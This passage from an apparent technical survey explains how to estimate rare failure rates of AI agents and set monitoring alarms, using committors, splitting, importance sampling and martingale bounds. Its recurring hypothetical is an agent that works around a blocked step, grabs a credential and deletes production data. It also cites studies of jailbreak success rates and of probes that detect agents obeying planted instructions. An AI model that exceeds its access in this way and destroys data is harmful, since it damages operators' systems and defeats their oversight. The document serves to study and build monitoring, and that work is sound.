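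If the agent went to W after each deletion to repair the damage, q⁻ would fall to 88/89 in W and C. One deletion in 89 would then follow an earlier deletion with no return to normal work in between. The rate ν would not include it, because ν covers only failures that start from safety.

Repairs also affect what the rate means. Lu and Nolen distinguish the overall frequency of transitions from the inverse of the average time a transition takes, counted from the system's first return to the starting set. Suppose the agent is out of service for 1,000 steps after each deletion. On average, it then fails once every 10,005 steps of calendar time, but still after 9,005 steps of operation. The second figure better measures how dangerous the agent is, because slow repairs lengthen the first without making the agent safer.

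### Finding the routes

The net current between two states is the current in one direction minus the current in the other. Metzner and colleagues use it to list the routes in order of importance. A route's bottleneck is the move with the smallest net current, and that current is the route's capacity. Their method finds the route with the largest capacity, subtracts this capacity from the net current of every move along it, and repeats the search on the remaining net currents. The capacities of the routes add up to ν.

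Suppose the four-state agent has a second route to failure: one step in 100 from W leads to a new state R, in which the agent runs its own script to reset the database. The chance of going from W to S falls to 0.84 so that the probabilities still sum to 1. From R, the agent deletes production data half the time and otherwise returns to S. It now fails once every 6,005 steps. The method first finds the route through the credential, S–W–C–F, which accounts for two thirds of the failures. The route through the script, S–W–R–F, accounts for the rest.

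As in the earlier maze example, net current shows the routes better than reactive density does. In a five-state example from Helfmann and colleagues, two thirds of the net current followed one route and one third followed the other. Reactive density was also high in a state on neither route, where many transitions made a long detour.

Net current, the forward flow between two states minus the backward flow, can still include detours. In a reversible system, it always runs from lower q to higher q, so it can't form loops. But an agent that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error and edits again may repeat this loop many times, always in the same direction, so there is no backward flow to cancel it. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (2021), which studies simulated populations rather than AI agents, splits each complete transition into one productive path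 and a number of unproductive cycles. We can do the same with an agent's logs by deleting every stretch between two visits to the same state.

Ranking individual routes can mislead when there are very many. Cameron and Vanden-Eijnden instead divide the states at a chosen value of q, sort the moves across the division by the current they carry, and count how many it takes to reach a given share of the total. If three moves carry 90% of the current, an operator can guard those three. If it takes 500, blocking individual moves won't help much, and limiting the agent's access in general makes more sense.

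### Where to put a safeguard

In the original four-state agent, every failure passes through all three surfaces, so a perfect safeguard at any of them would prevent every deletion. The safeguards differ in how much ordinary work they interrupt. Stopping the agent whenever it enters W causes about 89 interruptions for each deletion prevented, compared with about 5 for stopping it when it picks up the credential and 1 for blocking the deletion itself. Blocking the deletion interrupts the least work if the operator can recognise every destructive command, but if one gets through, no later safeguard can stop it.

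This agent has no transition state of the kind chemists might look for. *Identifying Transition States of Chemical Kinetic Systems using Network Embedding Techniques* (Mercurio and Liu, 2019) defines the transition state of a reversible system as the group of states near q = ½ that carries the most net current. An operator would also usually want to act well before failure became as likely as success.

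With two routes, the current shows how many failures involve the credential, but not how many would remain without it. That depends on what the agent does when it can't get one:

| Response to a blocked credential | Average steps between failures | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 6,005 | – |
| Returns to normal work | 18,203 | 67% |
| Stays in W and tries again | 17,203 | 65% |
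| Stays in W, but runs the script one time in five | 8,703 | 31% |

Adding a safeguard changes the transition probabilities, so both committors and the current must be recalculated from runs with the safeguard in place. The old current is still a good guide to which safeguards to test first.

### Why rates need better estimates than alarms

An alarm depends only on which side of a threshold q is on. In the four-state agent, with the threshold at 10%, an error of 0.01 in q doesn't change whether the alarm goes off in W or C. But the failure rate is proportional to the mean committor of the exit state, which here is q(W). If a model estimates q(W) as 0.021 when it is 0.011, the calculated rate rises by 89%, to one failure every 4,765 steps. An error of 0.01 in q(C) raises q(W) by only 5% if we calculate q(W) from q(C).

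With the exact committor, every surface gives the same rate. With an estimate, they can disagree:

| Surface | q(W) too high by 0.01 | q(C) too high by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Between S and W | +89% | 0 |
| Between W and C | −1% | +5% |
| Between C and F | 0 | 0 |

Calculating the rate at several surfaces is therefore an easy way to check a trained model. The rates at later surfaces depend on ρ(C), which is hard to estimate because the agent is in C for only 5 steps in 9,006, even though these rates look more accurate. At the last surface, we would effectively be counting deletions, which is what we wanted to avoid.

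Lorpaiboon and colleagues give a formula that averages over many surfaces. Choose any score ξ that is 0 on the safe set and 1 on the failure set. Then

ν = average of q⁻(Xₙ) q(Xₙ₊₁) ( ξ(Xₙ₊₁) − ξ(Xₙ) )

over a long run. Each surface gets a weight equal to the rise in ξ across it, so a score that rises only slightly between S and W gives little weight to the surface where errors matter most. This formula works for irreversible systems. For reversible ones, they show that their variational formula does better still, because its error in the rate depends on the *square* of the error in q. Agents don't have that protection.

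Computing a failure rate is in one way easier than building an alarm, because only the mean of q over exit states matters and errors in different states can cancel. A model that assigned the correct mean to every exit state would give the right rate, even though it would be useless as an alarm. But the error in the mean must be small relative to the mean itself, which is difficult when the mean is tiny. If the true mean is one in a million and a model never outputs less than one in 10,000, the calculated rate will be at least 100 times too high. Splitting is a better method for failures this rare.

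### Steady work and separate episodes

The long-run formulas assume that the agent receives a steady stream of similar work, that its behaviour stays stable, and that it keeps returning to the safe set. A model update breaks the assumption of stable behaviour. An agent that keeps adding to its memory may never settle into a long-run pattern.

How the system is reset after a failure is also an assumption. Baudel, Guyader and Lelièvre (2020), in *On the Hill relation and the mean reaction time for metastable processes*, study the error that comes from restarting a system in the wrong part of the safe set. They prove that this error is small if the system settles within the safe set much faster than it makes a transition. An agent that settles into a task within 50 steps and fails once every 9,000 would meet this condition. If most failures came in the first few steps after a restart, the condition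 would not hold, and the measured failure rate would depend heavily on how the operator restarts the agent.

Most agents work in separate episodes, each with a beginning and an end. We can then drop the long-run distribution and use the probability of being in each state at each step:

expected failures per episode = Σ Pr(Xₙ = x) Pₙ(x,y) qₙ₊₁(y),

where the sum runs over all steps n, all safe states x and all states y outside the safe set. Here q is the committor with a deadline, so it needs a rule for runs that are still undecided at the end. If every episode starts in the safe set and stops at the first failure, the sum is the probability that an episode fails. It again equals the average number of excursions times their mean committor at exit.

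When the mix of tasks changes, this calculation must be done separately for each kind of task. In the earlier example, q(W) was 0.02% on easy tasks and 4% on hard ones. Suppose an easy episode has one excursion on average and a hard episode has three. If 10% of episodes are hard, 1,000 episodes produce 300 × 0.04 + 900 × 0.0002 = 12.2 failures. If 20% are hard, they produce 24.2 failures. Multiplying the new number of excursions by the old average q would give a prediction of only 14.2.

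### Evidence from language-model agents

No published study appears to apply transition path theory to language-model agents. The nearest work, *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025), measures transition probabilities but not failure rates. It tests whether the transitions are reversible, in which case q⁻ would be 1 − q.

In one experiment, GPT-5 Nano received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and had to produce another such word. In a reversible system, the product of the transition probabilities around any loop is the same in both directions. The 140 three-word loops in the data were consistent with this. So were the results from a second system, which rewrote formulas to fit data and had 50,228 recorded transitions.

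These results probably don't carry over to agents that act on files and accounts. The state in both experiments was a single word or formula, which the model could always change back. The loop test also needs a measured probability for every move in both directions, so it would leave out any loop with an irreversible step. An agent that deletes a database can't restore it on the next step, so its backward committor has to be calculated separately from the forward one.

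The closest equivalent for routes is Chung and colleagues' comparison of web agents, which lines up successful and failed runs of the same task and finds the last state they shared. For most agents, the first wrong step after that state was most often opening the wrong item's page (33% to 79% of cases). The comparison identifies common turning points, but it doesn't show how often agents reach them or recover afterwards. The same logs could also be used to calculate the net moves between states on the way to failure, although the recorded states leave out whatever the agent remembers.

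## Estimating very small failure probabilities by splitting runs

The failure-rate formula requires the mean committor of the states that an agent enters when it leaves the safe set. If that mean is around one in a million, direct sampling is impractical. As with restarts, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, because the number of failures varies by about its own square root. Observing that many failures would take about 100 million runs.

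Splitting saves a run partway when it comes close to failure, then copies it and continues the copies from that point, so more of the computing goes into the states where failures begin. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *SCARCE* that engineers have used a version called subset simulation for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail.

### The algorithm

Splitting needs a score that a program can calculate from a saved state and that tends to rise as the agent gets closer to failure. Choose a series of increasing levels of this score, with failure itself as the last level. Then:

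1. Start n₁ runs from states that the agent enters on leaving the safe set. Continue each one until it reaches the first level or returns to safety, and save the complete state of every run that reaches the level.
2. Draw n₂ starting points at random from the saved states, with repeats. Restore a copy of each and continue it, with fresh random draws, until it reaches the next level or returns to safety.
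3. Repeat step 2 for each further level, up to failure.
4. Multiply the fractions of runs that reached the next level at each stage.

If pᵢ is the chance that a run from level i − 1 reaches level i before the safe set, then

q = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

A run that drops back below its starting level continues until it reaches the next level or the safe set. A run that jumps over several levels counts as having reached each of them. The last level has to be the actual failure, confirmed by checking files and accounts, because a high score alone doesn't mean anything went wrong.

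The relative variance of the estimate is approximately

(1 − p₁)/(p₁n₁) + (1 − p₂)/(p₂n₂) + … + (1 − pₘ)/(pₘnₘ),

if all the states saved at a level have the same chance of reaching the next one. A relative error of 10% corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01.

### Splitting the four-state agent

In the four-state example, an agent that is working around a blocked step (W) has a 1 in 89 chance of deleting data (F) before it returns to normal work (S). The natural level in between is C, where it holds the credential. From W it reaches C before S with probability 1/18, and from C it reaches F before S with probability 18/89. The product is 1/89, as it should be. For a 10% error we need

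17/n₁ + 3.94/n₂ = 0.01.

The total number of runs is smallest when n₁ and n₂ are proportional to the square roots of 17 and 3.94, which gives about 2,520 runs from W and 1,210 from C. About 140 of the runs from W reach C, and each supplies eight or nine copies. The total is about 3,700 runs, compared with 8,800 direct runs from W. The runs from W are also slightly shorter because they stop at C, and the total number of steps falls from about 10,400 to 4,300.

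Splitting saves many more runs when failures are rarer. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 10% error if one run in ten passes each level.

| Failure probability | Direct runs | Levels | Split runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 2 | 3,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 4 | 14,400 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 6 | 32,400 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 9 | 72,900 |

With m levels, the number of split runs is 900m², so it grows with the square of the number of zeros in the probability. The total depends little on the fraction of runs that pass each level. For example, twenty levels that half the runs pass would take 40,000 runs for a failure probability of about one in a million. Real samplers need somewhat more runs because copies of the same state are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues plan for 20,000 samples per level, or about 100,000 in total for a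 probability of 1 in 100,000, where direct sampling would take 10 million.

These savings depend on intermediate levels that runs pass fairly often. If an agent in C deleted data only once in a million times, a level at C would hardly help, because nearly all the difficulty would lie in the last step. With a language model, an operator can sometimes read the probability of that last step instead of waiting for it to happen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this for the event that a model writes a particular word. The method adds up the probabilities that the model gives the word at each position of an ordinary run, until the word appears. On average, this sum exactly equals the probability of the event. The estimate's relative error was about 1% even for the rarest events tested, with probabilities near one in a billion. But an agent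 can delete a database with many different commands, some of them inside scripts, so adding up the probabilities of one word would miss most of the ways to fail.

### Why the committor is the ideal score

The formula above assumed that all states saved at a level have the same committor. If their committors instead vary, with mean v and standard deviation s, the relative variance has an extra term, (s/v)² divided by the number of saved states. Making more copies of each state doesn't reduce this term, because every copy has the same committor as the original.

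If the score is the committor, the states at each level have about the same q, and the extra term almost disappears. Any score that ranks states in the same order as q works equally well, so the score doesn't have to be calibrated. But the score must change during a run, so a probe that distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones but gives every state of a task the same value provides no levels to split at.

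The example with the mistaken note shows that a less informative score requires more runs. In half of the excursions, the agent's plan contains a note wrongly describing the database as a disposable test copy, and q(C) is 0.384 with the note and 0.020 without it. A score based only on the credential puts both kinds of state at the same level. With that score, (s/v)² is 0.81, and the number of runs needed for a 10% error rises from 3,700 to about 5,800, still fewer than the 8,800 direct runs.

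The estimate stays correct on average for any score. Each run has a weight, and when it splits into ten copies, each copy gets a tenth of that weight and has the same chance of failing as the original would have had, so the expected weight that reaches failure doesn't change. An error in q(W) would only move the levels in splitting, but in the rate formula it causes an error in the failure rate, however much data we collect.

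The guarantee holds only if the state is fully restored, each copy gets fresh randomness, and the levels are chosen in advance. Many programs instead set each level so that the highest-scoring tenth of the current runs pass it. Wang and colleagues note that this can introduce a small bias, inversely proportional to the number of samples per level. An operator can avoid this bias by choosing the levels in a trial run and then starting again with new runs.

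Using the committor as the score is somewhat circular, since anyone who knew q exactly would not need splitting. Yang and colleagues make this point about text generation. They call the chance that the event eventually occurs, given the text so far, a perfectly aligned score, but before the first word this chance is the probability they want to estimate. Calculating it exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, and for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens. Learning it from ordinary runs is also hard, because so few of them fail. In practice the score has to be approximate, and splitting is useful because it still works with an approximate score.

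Splitting can miss a rare failure if its score ignores timing. Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, simulated a system of four repairable parts that breaks down only if the parts fail in a particular order. From 318 million direct runs, they estimated the chance of a breakdown within the time limit at about 5 in 10 million. One score counted the events still needed for a breakdown but ignored the timers that decide when each part fails or finishes its repair. With 50,000 runs, both splitting on this score and direct sampling gave an estimate of zero. Splitting on each of five scores that included the timers gave estimates between 3.3 and 8.7 in 10 million. Dengler and colleagues designed the system to show this difference, so the gain would probably be smaller in a typical system. An agent also has timers, such as the expiry of a temporary password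 or the remaining step budget, and a score based only on its latest action would ignore them.

### Experiments on language models

In 2018, before there were language-model agents, Uesato and colleagues used a learned failure predictor to choose test cases for reinforcement-learning agents. In 2019, Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers. Studies of language models have so far mostly covered single words, short texts or short dialogues, and none of those described below splits long runs of an agent that uses tools.

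Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study the smallest possible output, a single token. The event is that a model, given a random sequence of tokens, ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next. The score is that token's logit (the number the model converts into a probability) minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score is above zero.

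A single prediction involves no later randomness, so copies of the same input would stay identical. Parulekar and Liu therefore split the model's final activations instead of runs. They change each copy in small random steps and reject any step that would take it back below the current level. A probability distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs keeps the copies realistic.

The tests covered models with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. The rarest tokens occurred only about four times each, so their reference probabilities have a relative error of about 48%. Methods that searched for suitable input text often returned zero for the rarest tokens. An earlier method, which recombines parts of different activations, never returned zero but tended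 to overestimate. Splitting gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but had more scatter from token to token. Across the methods, this scatter ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

Which method did best depended on how the scoring weighted overestimates and underestimates. When they counted about equally, splitting scored best on two of the models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the method that overestimates scored best, so a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it. Parulekar and Liu traced some of splitting's severe underestimates to the fitted distribution, which gave too little probability to extreme activations. Some of the activations that splitting reaches may also not correspond to any actual text.

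SCARCE, the method of Wang and colleagues, computes its score from learned embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. In its language-model test, an attacking model had up to 20 turns to get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers. The best score came from the judge's activations and measured how far an answer lay along the direction in which the compressed activations varied most.

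The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the references were uncertain by about 28%, so the test can't show an accuracy of 2.6%. The test also didn't involve very rare events, since the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, often enough to count directly. The final rates are small because Wang and colleagues multiplied these success rates by an assumed share of hostile users. With one hostile user in 1,000, this gives 5 to 25 harmful answers per 100,000.

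SCARCE also ends at a high score instead of at the failure itself. To correct for this, it uses

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are failures and recall is the share of failures that score highly. Both come from labelled examples. For a different style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and a new one, fitted to labelled examples of that attack, gave 2.9%. An operator whose agent has never failed would have no such examples.

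Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. The proof gives no similar bound for estimates that are far too low, which are more dangerous.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use transition path sampling, a method from chemistry that finds new paths by changing known ones. They start with a complete text, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the new text using a rule that favours extreme scores, and repeat the process many thousands of times. Because they know how strongly the rule favours each score, they can correct for this bias and recover the model's ordinary probabilities.

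The model was TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Each text was a 100-token continuation of the same opening about a rhinoceros. The two scores were a standard index of reading difficulty and the log-probability of the text. Each analysis took about 400 million generated tokens. Direct sampling with a similar number of tokens produced few or no examples of most of the extreme scores, while path sampling gave estimates for scores orders of magnitude rarer.

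These estimates are rough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the sampling chains, some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly their own size, so they trust only the order of magnitude there. Many of the most "difficult" stories they sampled consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model assigned the repetition a high probability once it had begun. Dorman and colleagues suggest checking for repetition, which takes little compute, as an early sign of such texts.

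Path sampling can miss events that no small change leads to. Yang and colleagues used Dorman and colleagues' sampler to estimate the probability that a model writes a particular word. The estimates were accurate for moderately rare words, but the sampler found no examples when the probability was below about 1 in 100,000.

### Importance sampling from a modified model

An alternative to copying runs is to change the model so that it fails more often, and then correct for the change. Each failing run from the modified model counts as

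(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the modified model)

of a failure. If a text has a probability of one in a billion under the original model and 1 in 100 under the modified one, it counts as one ten-millionth. The average over all runs, with safe runs counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability, provided that the modified model can produce every failure the original can. For an agent, the probabilities of responses from websites and tools cancel in this ratio, so nobody has to know them.

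Yang and colleagues train the modified model by adjusting the original's weights. The training rewards a substitute signal, such as the average log-probability of the target word, and penalises large departures from the original model. They tested this on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters). For words that GPT-2 Small writes in a 50-token text with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. Even including training, it used more than 800 times less computation. The reduction was much smaller for events that required three different words in any order, where the best result used about 11 times less computation than direct sampling.

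Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from a model that developers have trained to avoid some failure. In their main example, Qwen3-8B had learned to compare passwords without leaking information through timing. They reverse the changes this training made to the token probabilities, then continue in the same direction until the failure is common. From about 1,000 labelled outputs at that point, they estimate the failure rate and how fast its logarithm changes, then extend a straight line back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Nothing guarantees that the line stays straight, but the method doesn't need the modified model to produce every kind of failure.

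Long runs are a problem for reweighting because the ratio is a product over every token the agent writes. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 5% per token and the differences are independent, the ratio varies by a factor of about 150 after 10,000 tokens, and a few runs would dominate the average. Splitting leaves the agent unchanged and uses no ratio, so it suits long runs better if the operator can save and restore the agent's state.

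### Signs of an unreliable estimate

An estimate of zero means only that no run got past one of the levels, and we can replace it with an upper limit. Suppose one run in 10,000 reaches the last level before failure, and none of 1,000 independent continuations from there fails. The 95% upper limit for that stage is 3 in 1,000, so the overall limit is about 3 in 10 million, ignoring the uncertainty in the earlier stages.

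An estimate based on many copies can still be unreliable if the copies descend from only a few runs. In the example with the mistaken note, suppose that only four runs from W reach C and that we make 1,000 copies of them. There is a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four has the note. The estimate of q(C) would then be about 2%, with an apparent error of less than half a percentage point, even though the true average is 20%. With many levels, all the final failures may descend from a single first-stage run. It therefore helps to record the ancestry of every copy and count how many separate first-stage runs led to a failure. The most reliable way to measure the error is to repeat the whole procedure several times with new starting runs and compare the answers.

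Routes that the score misses are harder to notice. In the earlier two-route example, a third of the deletions come from the agent's own reset script and never involve the credential. If the score counts only access to the credential, runs that take this route are never copied. The estimate is still correct on average, because first-stage runs occasionally reach deletion this way without being copied. But with 100 runs from W, there is a 57% chance that none does, and the estimate is then about a third too low. When one does, the estimate is usually too high. If the program ignores failures that bypass the level, the estimate is too low every time.

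Importance sampling has the same weakness. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of about 12 in 100,000. The modified model produced none of the failing programs that the original model had written, and the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. In another test, a single unusual failure with a large weight raised the estimate to 11 times the direct count. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can look stable even when the sample is missing whole groups of failures.

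For an agent, a simple check is to make the estimate with two different scores, such as one based on its access and one based on the commands in its plan. If the estimates differ by more than their errors, at least one score is probably missing a route to failure. It also helps to continue some randomly chosen low-scoring runs at every level, giving them more weight to make up for the ones dropped. If one of these runs fails, its transcript may show what the score left out.

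## Turning a committor into an alarm

Failure rates help an operator decide whether to use an agent. Once the agent is running, the operator also needs an alarm that goes off when a score crosses a threshold. If the score is a calibrated estimate of q and nobody intervenes, one in five alarms that go off at a score of 20% will be followed by failure before the agent returns to safety. If each excursion sets off at most one alarm and no failure bypasses the alarm, a threshold of q produces an average of 1/q alarms per failure.

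In the four-state example, q is 1/89 while the agent is working around a blocked step (W) and 18/89 once it holds a credential (C). With a threshold between these values, the alarm goes off at C. With a threshold below 1/89, it goes off at W. In the table, an excursion is sound if it would have returned to safety without help.

| Alarm at | Alarms per failure | Sound excursions interrupted per failure | Average steps from alarm to deletion |
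|---|---|---|---|
| W | 89 | 88 | 2.1 |
| C | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The earlier alarm gives about twice as much time to respond, but it interrupts more than 20 times as many sound excursions.

### When to act

Suppose a failure costs H, and intervening prevents it with probability r. Interrupting a sound excursion costs D, for example in lost time or a spoiled task. Doing nothing then costs qH on average, and intervening costs q(1 − r)H + (1 − q)D. Intervening is cheaper if

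q r H > (1 − q) D, or equivalently q > D/(D + rH).

The same monitor can need very different thresholds in different jobs. If a deletion is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption and intervening prevents 90% of deletions, the threshold is 0.11%. If a failure is only as bad as an interruption and intervening prevents half of failures, the threshold is 67%.

For the four-state agent, intervening at C is worthwhile if rH is more than 3.9 times D, and intervening at W is worthwhile if rH is more than 88 times D. These multiples are the numbers of interrupted sound excursions in the table.

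The rule compares acting now with never acting, but an operator can often wait. Suppose intervening prevents 90% of deletions at W but only 50% at C, where there is usually one step left. The rule favours acting at W if H is more than 98 times D. But compared with an alarm at C, an alarm at W interrupts 84 more sound excursions for every 0.4 extra deletions it prevents. The alarm at W is therefore better than waiting for C only if H is more than 210 times D.

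### How often q can reach the threshold

During an excursion, the true committor is a martingale, meaning that its expected change at the next step is zero, given everything so far. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, prove the same for a language model that writes by gradually filling in masked words, where the committor is the chance that the finished text meets a given requirement.

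This property limits how often an alarm can go off. Follow an excursion from a state with committor q₀, and stop when q first reaches a level a or when the agent returns to safety. If every excursion eventually ends, the average of q at the stopping point is still q₀. Excursions that return to safety without reaching a contribute 0 to this average, and the others contribute at least a each. Therefore

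q₀ ≥ a × Pr(q reaches a), so Pr(q reaches a) ≤ q₀/a.

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) use to limit false alarms in continuous monitoring.

For excursions from W and an alarm at C, the bound is (1/89)/(18/89) = 1/18, the share of excursions that go from W to C. The bound is exact because q at C equals the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the bound would be 11.2%, twice the true share of 5.6%, because q jumps past 10% to 20.2%.

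A similar bound applies to false alarms. In sound excursions, the odds q/(1 − q) do not rise on average, so the share of sound excursions that ever reach level a is at most the starting odds divided by the odds at a. From W to C, this bound is (1/88)/(18/71), or 4.5%, and it is again exact.

### Testing a score before any failure

The first bound also works as a calibration test. Suppose 1,000 excursions start with an average score of 1%. If the score is a true committor, we should expect at most 50 of them to reach 20%. If 120 do, the score is either too low at the start or too high later. An operator can use this test even on an agent that has never failed.

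A more sensitive test stops each excursion at the alarm or at its return to safety and compares the average score there with the average starting score. Suppose a model gives the correct 1.1% for W but 50% for C. In 1,000 excursions from W, the starting scores add up to 11. About 56 excursions reach C, where their scores add up to 28. Chance variation in the second total is only about 4, so the test would detect the error.

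A model that halves the true q in both W and C would still pass, because it gets the ratio right. Its error shows only when excursions continue to the end and some fail, which takes the score from half the true q to 1. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove the general result that a series of updated forecasts is calibrated, given all the forecasts so far, exactly when it forms a martingale with the outcome as its last term. They also caution that checking for an average change of zero becomes a formal test only under further assumptions. Here, it is enough that excursions are independent, because scores lie between 0 and 1.

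A score can also move around too much. For a true committor, the squared changes over a whole excursion add up to q₀(1 − q₀) on average. For an excursion starting from W, this average is 0.011. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) uses total movement as a second check alongside calibration and applies it to forecasts of basketball games. Random noise in a score increases the total movement. It also causes false alarms, because a single high value is enough to set one off.

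### Setting a threshold from successful runs

An operator who doesn't trust a score as a probability can still limit the rate of false alarms. The relevant rate is per run, because one false alarm is enough to interrupt a run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent checks.

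*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) therefore records the highest score in each successful run and sets the threshold near the top of these values. Limiting false alarms to 5% of successful runs, with 95% confidence, requires recording at least 59 successful runs, and limiting them to 1% requires at least 299.

Sadhuka and colleagues score a run by dividing its present odds of failure by its odds at the start. If the odds were exact, Ville's inequality would guarantee that at most 5% of successful runs ever reach a ratio of 20, so the threshold could be set without calibration runs. Because they estimate the odds from data, they still calibrate the threshold on successful runs. On one dataset, stopping runs at the alarm kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

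A limit on false alarms does not guarantee that the monitor detects anything. Gao tested probes that predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, and the chosen threshold was too high to be useful. A monitor may also exceed its limit on new data. Two other monitors, set for a 10% false-alarm rate, had rates of 19% and 20% on the test cases.

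### How much time is left

The committor gives the chance that failure comes first, but not how soon it comes. *Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations*, a 2021 paper on sudden breakdowns of the winds high above the Arctic, adds the expected lead time. This is the average time to the event in runs where it comes first. For an agent, we can estimate it by averaging the time to failure over the continuations that failed.

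The average can hide a wide spread, so it is better to calculate the whole distribution. Write q(x; n) for the earlier committor with a deadline, here n steps away. Then

Pr(failure within n steps, given that it comes first) = q(x; n)/q(x).

In the earlier example of a coding agent with production access, the agent is using a powerful token in state T. In state L, it has gone back to normal work but left the token in a file. The table counts only normal work without the token as safe.

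| State | q | Average lead time | Share of failures at the next step | Share more than 5 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, using the token | 8.8% | 27 steps | 57% | 41% |
| L, token left behind | 5.9% | 61 steps | 0 | 93% |

The average of 27 steps for T is misleading, since most failures from T come at the next step and most of the others come dozens of steps later, after the agent has passed through L. If the operator needs five steps to respond, 3.6% of alarms in T (41% of 8.8%) are followed by a failure that leaves enough time, compared with 5.5% of alarms in L. The alarm in L is therefore more useful, even though q is lower there. In the decision rule, r should count only failures that leave enough time to respond.

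Waiting for a higher q often leaves less time to act. In a model of the same Arctic winds, *AI Emulation of Stochastic Sudden Stratospheric Warming with Interpretable Latent Structure* (2026) finds that higher committors tend to go with shorter lead times. In *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the skill of a warning about a climate tipping point without specifying a time horizon, and that the warning's value depends on the costs of false and missed alarms.

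### PREWARN: alarms before and after the onset

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREWARN, a procedure for testing whether alarms come before a failure begins. It requires the position of each failure's first token, called the onset. It sets the alarm threshold on validation data to allow a chosen error rate, then compares the time of each alarm with the onset.

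They applied it to repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. For each of 3,630 prompts, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each wrote ten responses. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels for the test responses. The monitors were linear probes on the models' activations, with thresholds set so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses triggered an alarm.

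On the Apertus model, the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer. But at the best layer, the probe flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the loop began as it did at the worst. AUROC didn't reflect this difference because it used only each response's highest score, which usually came well after the loop had begun. A rule that flagged only the last token of responses that hit the limit had an AUROC of 0.999, even though that was too late to give any warning.

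| Model | Probe's first alarm came before the loop | Same for random alarms | Median time of the probe's first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Part of the apparent ability to predict loops may also come from response length, because on Apertus and Llama the loops typically began after a healthy response would have ended. Repetition loops are also easy to locate, whereas the onset of an agent's harmful act would be harder to mark because it may begin with a plan many steps earlier.

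### An accurate critic that lowered success

Even an early and accurate alarm can do harm if the response to it disrupts runs that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict from each step whether an agent would fail its task. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from new tasks, though there were only 21 such tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

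On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions lowered the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. The success rate of an agent based on GLM-4.7 stayed at 70% with the same intervention and fell to 67% with the least successful intervention.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference by comparing runs with and without the critic. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts. The success rate then changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so the intervention helps only if

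p > d/(r + d).

This is the earlier decision rule applied to the average run, with the cost of an interruption equal to d failed tasks.

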